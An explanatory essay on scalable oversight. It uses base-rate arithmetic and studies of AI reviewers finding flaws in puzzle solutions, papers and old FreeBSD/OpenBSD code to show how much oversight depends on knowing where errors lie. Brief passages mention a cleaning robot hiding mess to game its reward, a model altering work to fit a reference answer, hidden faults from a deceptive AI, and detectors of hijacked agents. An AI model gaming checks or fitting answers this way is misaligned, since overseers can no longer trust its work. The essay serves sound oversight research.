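# AI oversight that depends on a human knowing where the errors are

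## Finding an error and confirming one

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone, usually with help from other AI systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In one family of proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, a model criticises an answer and a person uses the criticisms to grade it. The overseer is the person or system responsible for the final judgement.

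The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the running example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. They are perfectly able to judge this, but nobody has a few hours to spend on every training run, so the developers reward the robot for something quicker to measure, such as the absence of visible dirt. A robot that hides the mess under the rug can then score as well as one that cleans.

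The field also exists because some work is hard to judge however long one spends on it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both reasons, citing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of tasks like summarising whole books or writing intricate code. For now, the shortage of time looks like the more immediate problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing 75% or more of their new code, and argue that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code exceeds what an expert can understand. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of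 AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol, which is meant to make AI review trustworthy, in production.

### Looking, recognising, confirming

Checking a long piece of work involves choosing where to look, recognising faults, and confirming any fault that someone reports. These steps differ a good deal in difficulty, although they feel like a single act on a short text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, start from the premise that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". Much of the hope for AI-assisted oversight rests on this premise, because a person could then verify errors that a machine had found. They also trained each language model on several distinct tasks together: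 saying whether an answer had any flaw, writing a criticism that named the flaw, and judging whether a given criticism was valid. When the answers were summaries of texts, the models were better at recognising that an answer was poor than at stating why.

Rescue services have long had a formula for part of this. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to planning searches for survivors, the probability of success is the probability that the survivors are in the search area, multiplied by the probability of detecting them if they are there. The same product works for faults:

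*chance of catching a fault = chance that the reviewer examines the faulty item × chance that the reviewer recognises the fault on examining it*

The chance of finding something is the chance that it is in the search area multiplied by the chance of spotting it if it is there. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, but it is easy to quote one number and forget the other. The U.S. Coast Guard guide gives the example of an aircraft crew with a 75% chance of spotting a liferaft if it is in the stretch of sea below them. The crew's chance of finding the raft is unknown until somebody estimates how likely it is to be there.

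A reviewer that recognises 80% of the faults it examines, but has time for only 100 of 1,000 items, drawn at random, has an 8% chance of catching any particular fault. Perfect recognition would raise that chance to 10%, and time for another 100 items would raise it to 16%. Knowing which 100 items held all the faults would raise it to 80%, with no change in the reviewer's skill or workload.

An AI reviewer can, in principle, read all 1,000 items, so the share of errors it catches depends entirely on how well it recognizes them. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one AI model write short Python functions and a model from a different company audit them, using hidden tests to determine which functions were faulty. The auditor was given the full code of all 110 faulty functions, and a single reading caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings caught 30.0%, counting a function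 as caught if any one reading flagged it.

That second figure is lower than it may look. If every fault were equally visible and the readings were independent, eight readings that each caught 10.7% would together catch about 60%. The repeated readings evidently kept finding the same easy faults. The test was hard because every faulty function had already passed a set of visible tests, and unclear specifications may explain some of the shortfall. Twenty readings by models from three families left 57 functions unflagged, and two AI raters later judged that the specifications for 44 of them never settled what the correct behaviour was.

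### Directed checks and open search

A directed check is a question about a place or kind of fault that the overseer has already picked out. Someone going through a monthly card statement makes a directed check when they ask their partner about a particular line ("Did you spend £64 on petrol on the 9th?") or a kind of fault ("Did any shop charge us twice?"). An open search is a request to find any faults in the whole, such as "Is anything wrong with this statement?" The partner may answer the petrol question instantly, yet read the whole statement twice without pausing at that line.

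Knowing only what kind of error to look for can make errors much easier to find. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took step-by-step AI explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and damaged some of them by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then gave the same explanations to an AI judge under three different instructions. The judge caught 31% of the missing steps when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of damage, and 90% when told to check for a missing premise.

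The instruction aimed at omissions produced the last gain, but it also made the judge less accurate elsewhere. False alarms on undamaged explanations rose from 20% under the first two instructions to 50%, and detection of contradictions fell from 98% to 82%. The definitions improved detection without raising false alarms, but they listed exactly the three faults that the researchers had inserted. An overseer in ordinary use would have to guess that list. Park and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, writing that the faults that most need catching are "precisely those the operator has not anticipated".

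Telling a reviewer to be careful seems to help less. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that stressed verification raised two models' detection of known errors in manuscripts from 12.1% to 22.2%. Follow-up questions can also change a correct verdict to an uncertain one. In a very small exercise, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a model caught three of five planted chemistry errors at first and the other two in the next turn, but in that turn it also changed its verdict on the sound version from accepted to indeterminate.

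### The same reviewer at two base rates

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reported faults that are real. The base rate is the share of examined items that are faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as faulty.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a reviewer has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It reports 8 of the faulty items and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so its precision is about 14% (8 of roughly 58 reports).

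Now suppose the overseer gives this reviewer a single item that the overseer already thinks is 50% likely to be faulty. Out of 100 such items, the reviewer would report faults in 40 of the 50 faulty ones and in two or three of the 50 sound ones. A report of a fault would therefore be right about 94% of the time.

The reviewer has not changed. The overseer supplied the information, and the formula shows how much. In the form that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that monitor other AI systems, uses for the same purpose, it runs:

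*precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)*

A report from this reviewer multiplies the odds of a fault by 16, which is 80% divided by 5%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, or a 14% probability, while even odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But the overseer had to multiply an item's odds by 99 to bring it from 1 in 100 to even odds, so by this measure the overseer contributed more than the reviewer. To reach 94% unaided at the same recall, the reviewer would need to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 20 to about one in 2,000.

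| Chance of a fault before review | After the reviewer reports a fault | After the reviewer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

The right-hand column shows the chance that an item is faulty even though the reviewer found nothing. When an overseer already has a strong suspicion, that chance is 17%, so the overseer should not drop the suspicion. In the open search it is only 0.2% per item, but the roughly 940 items the reviewer passed still include two faulty ones, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

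The example assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for the suspicious item, which may be too low, because an item that has caught an overseer's eye probably looks faulty even when it is sound. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in software that watches for AI agents an attacker has taken over. With attacks in 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks, so its false-alarm rate more than tripled. Tripling the rate in the example would lower the 94% to 84%, which is still far above 14%, so the point holds, though less strongly.

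Low precision is tolerable if confirming a report is quick. If a person needs half an hour per item, confirming 58 reports takes 29 hours, while inspecting all 1,000 items would take 500. So it is sensible to have an AI search for faults and a person check the ones it reports, which is roughly what Saunders and colleagues had in mind. These checks catch the AI reviewer's false alarms but not the faults it misses, because the person only checks what it reports. The reviewer misses two faults in ten at 80% recall, and would miss seven in ten at the 30% recall that Dong measured.

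*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to check only high-value decision points, where faults would matter most. This can raise the base rate of faults among the cases examined, and with it the precision of the checks, but reviewers will miss every fault that occurs elsewhere.

### What a test measures when it hands over the faulty item

Many tests of AI reviewers give the model a short passage or a single function that contains a fault and ask what is wrong. These tests measure recognition, because whoever built them has already chosen what the model examines. A reviewer that scores 80% catches 80% of faults when someone has put them in front of it. That score is very weak evidence of how many it would catch in a million lines of code, where it has to decide for itself what to examine closely.

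A test can also overstate a reviewer's accuracy if it contains a higher share of faulty items than real work does. *SAGA* (2026), on a tool for detecting security flaws, gives a hypothetical example in which a detector gets 90% recall and 82% precision on a test set that is half faulty. It also cites software projects where the share of defects was as low as about 7%. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be about 25%. If every item in the test is faulty, the score means almost nothing, because a reviewer that marks everything as faulty gets a perfect score.

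The test also needs sound items, to show how often the auditor flags correct work. In Dong's experiment, the auditor had 30.0% recall and also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions, so a flag less than doubled the odds of a fault. But someone has to confirm that the sound items are sound, which means searching them for errors without knowing where, or whether, there are any. In two of his other studies, on reported results and on datasets, Dong read every flag on a supposedly clean item and found that the auditor had caught real defects he had accidentally introduced while building the test.

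In a laboratory, researchers know where the faults are because they put them there or have an answer key. An overseer in ordinary use has no such key, and if the AI under review is trying to hide something, the faults may be where the overseer would not suspect them. Which kinds of oversight still work when nobody knows in advance where the faults are?

Financial auditing is a useful comparison because auditors must give an opinion on accounts that are far too large to check entry by entry and are prepared by managers who sometimes have reason to mislead them. The profession has therefore had to work out where to look, how many entries to sample and how large an error must be to matter. Researchers have studied how well auditors make these judgments.

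## Mistakes in worked solutions and scientific papers

Language models usually solve puzzles in written steps, so a reader can trace a wrong answer back to the step where the reasoning first failed. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used such solutions to measure how well models find mistakes separately from how well they fix them. They collected 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order.

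The mistakes are often easy to see. In one solution, the model has four words to sort and leaves one out at the fourth step. For four of the five tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, the bracket puzzles. GPT-4, the best of five AI models, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of cases when it judged one step at a time and in 40% when it read each solution as a whole. The more closely a method had the models examine each step, the worse they did on solutions with no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this is because every extra judgement is another chance of a false alarm.

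To measure how well PaLM 2 could correct mistakes, the researchers deleted the first wrong step and everything after it. Without being told what was wrong with the step, PaLM 2 rewrote it, with up to eight attempts to produce something different, and then continued to a new answer. As a control, the researchers also restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Average number of steps | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location |
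|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Working out an order | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing where the error was roughly doubled the success rate on most tasks and more than tripled it on the longest solutions, where a random guess rarely lands near the mistake. But the effect was smaller than the paper's title suggests. On every task, most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the exact location, and much of the improvement came from having another attempt.

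The procedure also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end up correct. For the swapped-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that redoing the marked steps would raise the model's accuracy to 68.6% if it started out right half the time, but lower its accuracy to 92.8% if it started out right 99% of the time. The base-rate problem recurs here even though the hints about error locations are perfect.

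### Knowing the right answer

An overseer who doesn't know where a mistake is may still know what the correct solution looks like. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested how much this helps. They gave six models incorrect step-by-step student solutions to grade-school and harder maths problems, and asked for the first wrong step. They repeated the test with a correct reference solution alongside. In a third version, each model first used the reference to correct the student's solution, keeping the student's approach, and then compared the corrected version with the original.

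On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o found the first wrong step 54.5% of the time without help, 63.6% with the reference and 64.6% with the corrected version. On the harder problems, the figures were 39.3%, 43.7% and 49.4%. The reference added between 4 and 15 points for five of the six models, although the title suggests it was nearly useless. The further gain from the corrected version was usually smaller, but it was larger for Llama 3 70B, the weakest of those five.

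Even when given a correct solution, every model still missed the first mistake in more than a third of the incorrect student solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. One reason is that the student's solution and the reference can take different approaches. If the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown, and the reference takes three steps and doesn't, the model can't compare them line by line. How closely the two solutions matched was the best predictor of whether a model would find the mistake. Whether the model could solve the problem itself made very little difference.

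The sixth model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, is tuned for solving maths problems. On the grade-school set, its score fell with each kind of help, from 45.0% to 30.4% to 19.1%. When it tried to correct a student's solution, it often left the first mistake in place and changed later steps so that the final answer matched the reference. This is a problem for an overseer who plans to give a reviewer the expected answer, because the reviewer can alter the work to fit that answer instead of checking it.

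The models in these two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. The comparisons between conditions are still useful because each experiment varied the help given to the same reviewer.

### Errors in whole papers

A reviewer has far more places to look for an error in a scientific paper than in a ten-step solution. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, identify the main claims of papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. The models then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held, which produced 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Three researchers checked a sample of 58 errors, with two assessing each one, and both judged the error valid in 57 cases.

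Five models read the altered papers with instructions to look for errors, and each could list up to ten suspect passages per paper in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in its first choice for 9.0% of papers, in its first three for 19.2%, and in its full list for 39.1%. A person checking its full lists for 100 papers might have to read 1,000 passages to find 39 planted errors. Some of the other passages may have contained real mistakes already in the papers, but the test had no way to count those.

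The planted errors were also deliberately harder than average. Each inserting model judged whether its own errors were too easy and then tried to find them in the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the model rated too easy or found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The 39.1% is therefore a score on errors that one reader had already missed, which may be closer to what remains in a paper after its authors have checked it. GPT-5 later found 30.9% of its own remaining errors, all of which it had missed before. The final scoring was more lenient than the filter, which probably explains some of this, but a second reading does seem to catch errors that the first missed, as Dong's repeated readings of code did.

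SPOT is a set of 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced it in 2025. At the time, every model tested scored below 22%.

That figure is out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports new results on part of the set, the 29 equation and proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single pass. Google's review tool, which uses more computation per paper, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

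This result overstates how well the model would do across all of science. The Google researchers chose errors that are easy to verify, and an error in an equation is easier to pin down than a badly chosen control group. The retractions were public, so the newer model may have been trained on some of them. Recall also doesn't measure how many false reports a reader would have to sort through. But the rise from under 22% to over 50% in about a year, even on a favourable subset, is strong evidence that the 2025 scores understate what current models can find.

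### Search questions and scan questions

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built the ScholScan test in *Not Search, but Scan* around a distinction similar to the one between directed checks and open search. The test contains 1,800 questions about 715 papers. Some of the papers' faults come from public reviews of rejected papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted the rest into accepted ones.

One example is a study of bone growth in which researchers injected a fluorescent dye, calcein, and later measured how far the bone had grown. They left only a day between labels, which is too short to measure a growth rate. A search question reveals the problem: "What methodological issues arise from short-interval calcein labeling?" The scan question for the same fault is "Assess the Methods section for Measurement & Operationalization issues". A model answering the scan question has to find the one-day interval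 itself and connect it to the growth rates reported elsewhere in the paper.

The scan question is still a directed check, although a broad one, because it names a section and a kind of fault. An overseer with no suspicions would have to ask a vaguer question. That question would probably be harder to answer, since Park and colleagues' judge caught far fewer missing steps without a list of possible faults.

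The best score was 30.3 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the papers as text. GPT-5 scored 22.5. Gemini may have led partly because it drafted the questions, although human experts revised many of them and threw out almost half. An answer scores nothing unless it identifies the intended fault, and then loses points for weak evidence and incomplete reasoning. An answer that matches half of the expected chain of reasoning gets a quarter of the marks for that part. The two models must therefore have found at least 30.3% and 22.5% of the faults, and probably more.

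The score also falls when an answer lists other faults. With *n* unrelated faults, Li and colleagues multiply it by

*0.9^min(n, 2) × exp(−0.6 × max(n − 2, 0)^1.5)*

Reporting one extra fault lowers the score by 10%, and reporting two lowers it by 19%. The penalty rises to 56% for three, 85% for four and 96% for five. A reviewer that finds the right fault and explains it perfectly, but also reports five others, scores less than 4 out of 100.

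Some penalty is justified because a model could otherwise score well by complaining about everything, and somebody has to read the complaints. But the formula treats a second real fault the same as an invented one. A rejected paper quite likely has several faults, and a thorough reviewer would lose most of its score for reporting them all. This makes the score a poor measure for an overseer who wants to know about every fault.

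### When the right pages are supplied

The usual remedy for long documents is retrieval, in which software gives the model only the passages that best match a question. This works for the calcein question because the relevant passages contain the word "calcein". It works much less well for a general question about measurement problems, because a faulty passage may look nothing like the question.

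Li and colleagues compared several retrieval methods, and the top five passages from each contained less than half of the relevant material. The language model Qwen3-Thinking scored 17.4 when given the whole paper and between 6.8 and 16.7 with retrieval. For a different model, which read the papers as images, one method that alternates between looking and reasoning raised the score from 7.0 to 10.9, and the other methods reduced it almost to zero.

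The researchers also gave each model exactly the right pages. Qwen3-Thinking's score rose from 17.4 to 24.5, and the image-reading model's fell from 7.0 to 6.5. This brought the chance of examining the faulty material, in the earlier formula, close to 100%, but the models still lost at least three quarters of the available points. Some of those points were for evidence and reasoning, so the lost points overstate how many faults the models missed. Still, looking in the wrong place seems to have been only part of the problem. The models also failed to see what was wrong with the pages they were given, or to explain it properly.

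This complicates the lesson many readers would take from Tyen and colleagues, that models can correct mistakes once somebody has located them. In a puzzle, the marked step is a single line, and the model only has to write a better one. Knowing the right page of a paper helps less, because the model may still have to search dense and mostly correct text for a fault that may only show up when it compares two statements.

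### Reviewing, checking and being strict

People who don't suspect an error tend to ask AI for a general review. According to Xi and colleagues, Liu and Shah tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 13 papers, each containing one deliberate error. It did poorly when asked to review the paper and better when asked to look for errors. Xi and colleagues compare this with human reviewers, who may judge each criterion less well when they have to assess several at once. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but asking explicitly for errors takes little effort, and anyone using AI to check a paper probably should do it.

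Telling models to judge more strictly can make them reject sound work as well as unsound work. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals, extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and stripped of results. Each model had to decide whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals that human reviewers had rated unsound. A stricter prompt told them to treat a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approvals of unsound proposals then fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

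Under the ordinary prompt, models on average rejected 26.0% of the unsound proposals and 8.2% of the sound ones, so a rejection roughly tripled the odds that a proposal was unsound. Under the strict prompt, they rejected 80.1% of the unsound proposals and 63.8% of the sound ones, so a rejection raised those odds by only about a quarter. Models caught many more unsound proposals under the strict prompt, but mostly because they rejected more of everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did best under the strict prompt, rejecting 72.2% of the unsound proposals and approving 66.4% of the sound ones.

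The human ratings are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. To check whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

Some of these approvals came from models that had noticed the flaw. One proposal described a speech system that would train on sound and video together but run on sound alone. The system was supposed to have lower running costs than one that used both, but the proposal included no measurements of cost. GPT-5.4 pointed out the gap and still rated the proposal as sound. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the planned experiments might already cover the missing measurements. An overseer would have found the problem by reading GPT-5.4's comments, but not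 by looking only at the verdicts. To find faults, it seems better to ask for a list of them than for a single overall judgement.

### A much higher score on shorter texts

In a test from April 2026, GPT-5.4 caught 97% of planted flaws. The testers wrote one flaw into each of 59 descriptions of single machine-learning experiments. In one, the plan limited a competing neural network to the size of one small component of the new method, supposedly to make the comparison fair, which severely weakened the competing network. The models saw only the altered description and had to list everything wrong with it, rating each problem critical, notable or minor. They got credit if they listed the planted flaw as critical or notable.

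Most of the gap between GPT-5.4's 97% and the FLAWS scores reported by Xi and colleagues must come from differences between the tests rather than progress since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested on both, found 86% of the flaws in the short experiment descriptions but only 21.5% of the errors in full papers, even with ten guesses per paper. That difference of more than 60 points is much larger than the 11 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on the experiment descriptions.

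Length is an obvious possible explanation. A description of one experiment contains perhaps a few dozen statements, and a model can check each one. But the tests also differed in other ways. Xi and colleagues removed the easy errors and required models to mark the faulty text, with a limit of ten passages. In the April test, a model could list as many flaws as it liked, with no penalty for false ones. Isolating the effect of length would require showing the same models the same flaws both in an extract and in the full paper, and scoring both the same way.

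The short test also leaves little room for progress to show, because a model can't improve much on 86%. Newer models have gained only 11 points on it, but the Google results on SPOT suggest that they have improved a good deal more on full papers.

Ho and colleagues provide evidence of a further difference between planted faults and accidental ones. They took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments had nothing to do with the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77.0% to 1.0%. With the same ordinary prompt, the model still approved 35.4% of the proposals that reviewers had rated unsound. Those proposals were about as long as the altered ones, but their faults were the kind that researchers make by accident and fail to notice. Human raters also disagree more about such faults, so part of the gap may be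 noise in the labels.

Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a reviewer would do on natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), which describes a test with 100 planted errors in ten papers, lists as its most important limitation that nobody knows how well the results carry over to natural errors. It would be better to weight each kind of error by how often it turns up in a random sample of papers, but somebody would first have to find the errors in that sample.

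Planted errors are not always real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inspected 40 of the errors its software had generated and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. If that sample is typical, a perfect reviewer might correctly leave up to about one in six of the planted errors unflagged.

False alarms are even harder to measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a careful design in which AI reviewers read four versions of each paper: the original and three with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. Complaints about the original give an estimate of the false-alarm rate. But a published paper can contain real errors that nobody has reported, as some of Dong's supposedly clean items did, so an expert still has to check each complaint.

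## Software flaws found with and without a hint

Programmers made the security flaws in old software by accident, and experts overlooked them for years, so they lack one weakness of planted errors. In April 2026, several companies disagreed in public about how much help an AI model needs to find these flaws.

The dispute began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to selected partners because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described some of the flaws it had found. One was a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD, whose file-sharing code could copy more data from the network than it had room for. Another was a much subtler 27-year-old error that let an outsider crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating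 system known for its security. The error was in how OpenBSD tracks data it has sent that the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The ratio, roughly 400, is a crude estimate of how many times more a search costs when nobody knows where to look. It is probably too high, since the other runs produced several dozen other findings.

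### One function, with context

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving eight cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own and telling them that it handles login data from the network and that the sender supplies the length of one field. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

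The OpenBSD flaw was harder. It depends on three causes that are harmless separately, and only one of the eight models explained how they combine. Another got part of the way, and a third called the code robust. The models had a hint here too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test them), notes that the prompt told the models to consider what happens when a counter wraps around, which is one of the three causes.

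Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He claims only that cheap models can do much of the analysis once something has isolated the right function. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, people who cited the test publicly often claimed far more.

The test also included no sound code for comparison. Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on both versions, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b reported no flaw in every run on the repaired code, while three models wrongly reported one every time. Their usual argument was that an attacker could supply a negative length, which is impossible because the program stores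 the length as a number that can't be negative.

A report from these models therefore raised the odds of a flaw by only 50%. The repaired function still handles untrusted data in a small space, so it is the sort of code an overseer would suspect even though it is sound.

Another test in the same article supports the same conclusion. Fort gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java code that looks like a textbook security hole but is harmless, because it discards the user's input without using it. Most of them, including GPT-OSS-120b, called it a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b had been the most reliable model on the repaired FreeBSD code, so judging one suspicious piece of code correctly is weak evidence that a model will do so with another.

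### The whole file or the function alone

On 17 April, a second security company, Semgrep, tested how much of AISLE's result depended on isolating the function. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function. Semgrep didn't test a more detailed hint, but argued that AISLE's prompts had provided one.

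The table shows how many runs out of eight succeeded. For the OpenBSD function alone, a run counts as a success if the model gave at least two of the three causes. For the FreeBSD function alone, it counts if the model reported the right flaw, with or without the details.

| Flaw and model | Whole file: right function mentioned | Whole file: right function as main finding | Function alone: flaw found |
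|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenBSD, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD, DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenBSD, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| FreeBSD, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 0 | 7 |

These figures come from Semgrep's run-by-run records, which differ slightly from its totals. The least certain entry is DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function, for which Semgrep reports no successes in its text. In at least one of its OpenBSD runs, DeepSeek R1 described the causes correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

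Across both flaws, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs with the whole file, and found the flaw in 64 of 80 runs with the hint of being given only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned the faulty OpenBSD function when given the whole file, but identified at least two of the three causes in every run with the function alone. Nearly all of its difficulty with that flaw was in locating the function. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in every run of both kinds, so the hint did not help. On the FreeBSD flaw, the same hint raised Gemini's successes from zero to eight.

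Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". The models did better than that in its own results, unless being shown the right function counts as such a hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the models mostly failed even when shown the right function with no other hint, but this doesn't match Semgrep's records.

In some of the failed whole-file runs, the model named the right function, but not first. Claude Opus 4.6 did this with the FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs. An overseer who read the whole answer would have seen the right function, but would also have had to check the wrong suggestion. Across all 80 whole-file runs, the models mentioned the right function 21 times.

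Eight runs is a small number, since a model that found a flaw in one run out of five would still miss it in all eight about 17% of the time. If the model were cheap, an overseer could run it more often, and Semgrep acknowledges that ten runs at a tenth of the price can make sense.

Even the whole-file condition contained a large hint, because Semgrep had chosen the file. The core of FreeBSD has roughly 35,000 files. Someone who didn't know which one was faulty would have had to repeat the test on all of them and then work out which reports were true.

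### Scanning every file

By the time Semgrep published its test, AISLE had tried a scanner that gives every file to a cheap model, so nobody has to choose where to look. Fort describes the scanner in *System Over Model*.

The case for doing this is stronger than the first AISLE test suggests. On a limited budget, an expensive model can examine only part of a very large codebase, which makes it, in Fort's phrase, "one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look". If the model recognises 90% of the flaws it examines but the budget covers only a tenth of the files, chosen at random, it catches 9% of all the flaws. A cheaper, weaker model that recognises only 30% but reads every file catches 30%.

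AISLE's scanner works in three stages. First, a model writes a briefing on what each file's code does and where outside data enters it. In a second request, the scanner gives the model this briefing with examples of common memory errors and prompts it to find flaws. The model then reviews each reported flaw sceptically over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, before making a final decision. The main scan used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, for all three stages.

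Fort first tried the scanner on the known FreeBSD flaw, using the whole 1,653-line file. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of those models had also taken part in AISLE's earlier test, which gave them the function alone and a single request. In that test, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm in 4 of 9. With the scanner, they found it in 6 of 9 and raised one false alarm. The scanner's extra stages seem to have removed most of the false alarms, but the models also missed the flaw more often, perhaps because they had to search a whole file.

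GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three of its runs with AISLE's scanner, compared with two of eight runs in Semgrep's whole-file test. So a model's poor score on a whole file is weak evidence of what it could do with a better procedure. But the comparison favors the scanner, because its prompts described common kinds of memory error, including this one. AISLE also wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, and appears to have counted a run as successful if the flaw was anywhere among the reports, while Semgrep required it to be the main finding.

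The scan of unfamiliar code is much better evidence, because nobody can hint at a flaw that nobody knows about. Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD files, or 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and all of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100. Hundreds of reports passed the sceptical review. AISLE sorted them by the model's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 closely, with help from AI coding assistants.

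Some of those reports were right. One of the people who maintain FreeBSD's code confirmed a bug in the same file-sharing system where Mythos Preview had found its flaw. AISLE also reported a memory error that had apparently been there for about 26 years, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating how serious it was when Fort wrote. The model found these bugs even though, according to Fort, it couldn't reliably format its own output.

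Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably found only a handful, and some weren't found by any model. He expects this approach to miss many of the more complex logic errors that AISLE's full system catches, and acknowledges that the sceptical review sometimes rejects real bugs. He also scanned OpenBSD and reported some possible bugs, but doesn't claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw again.

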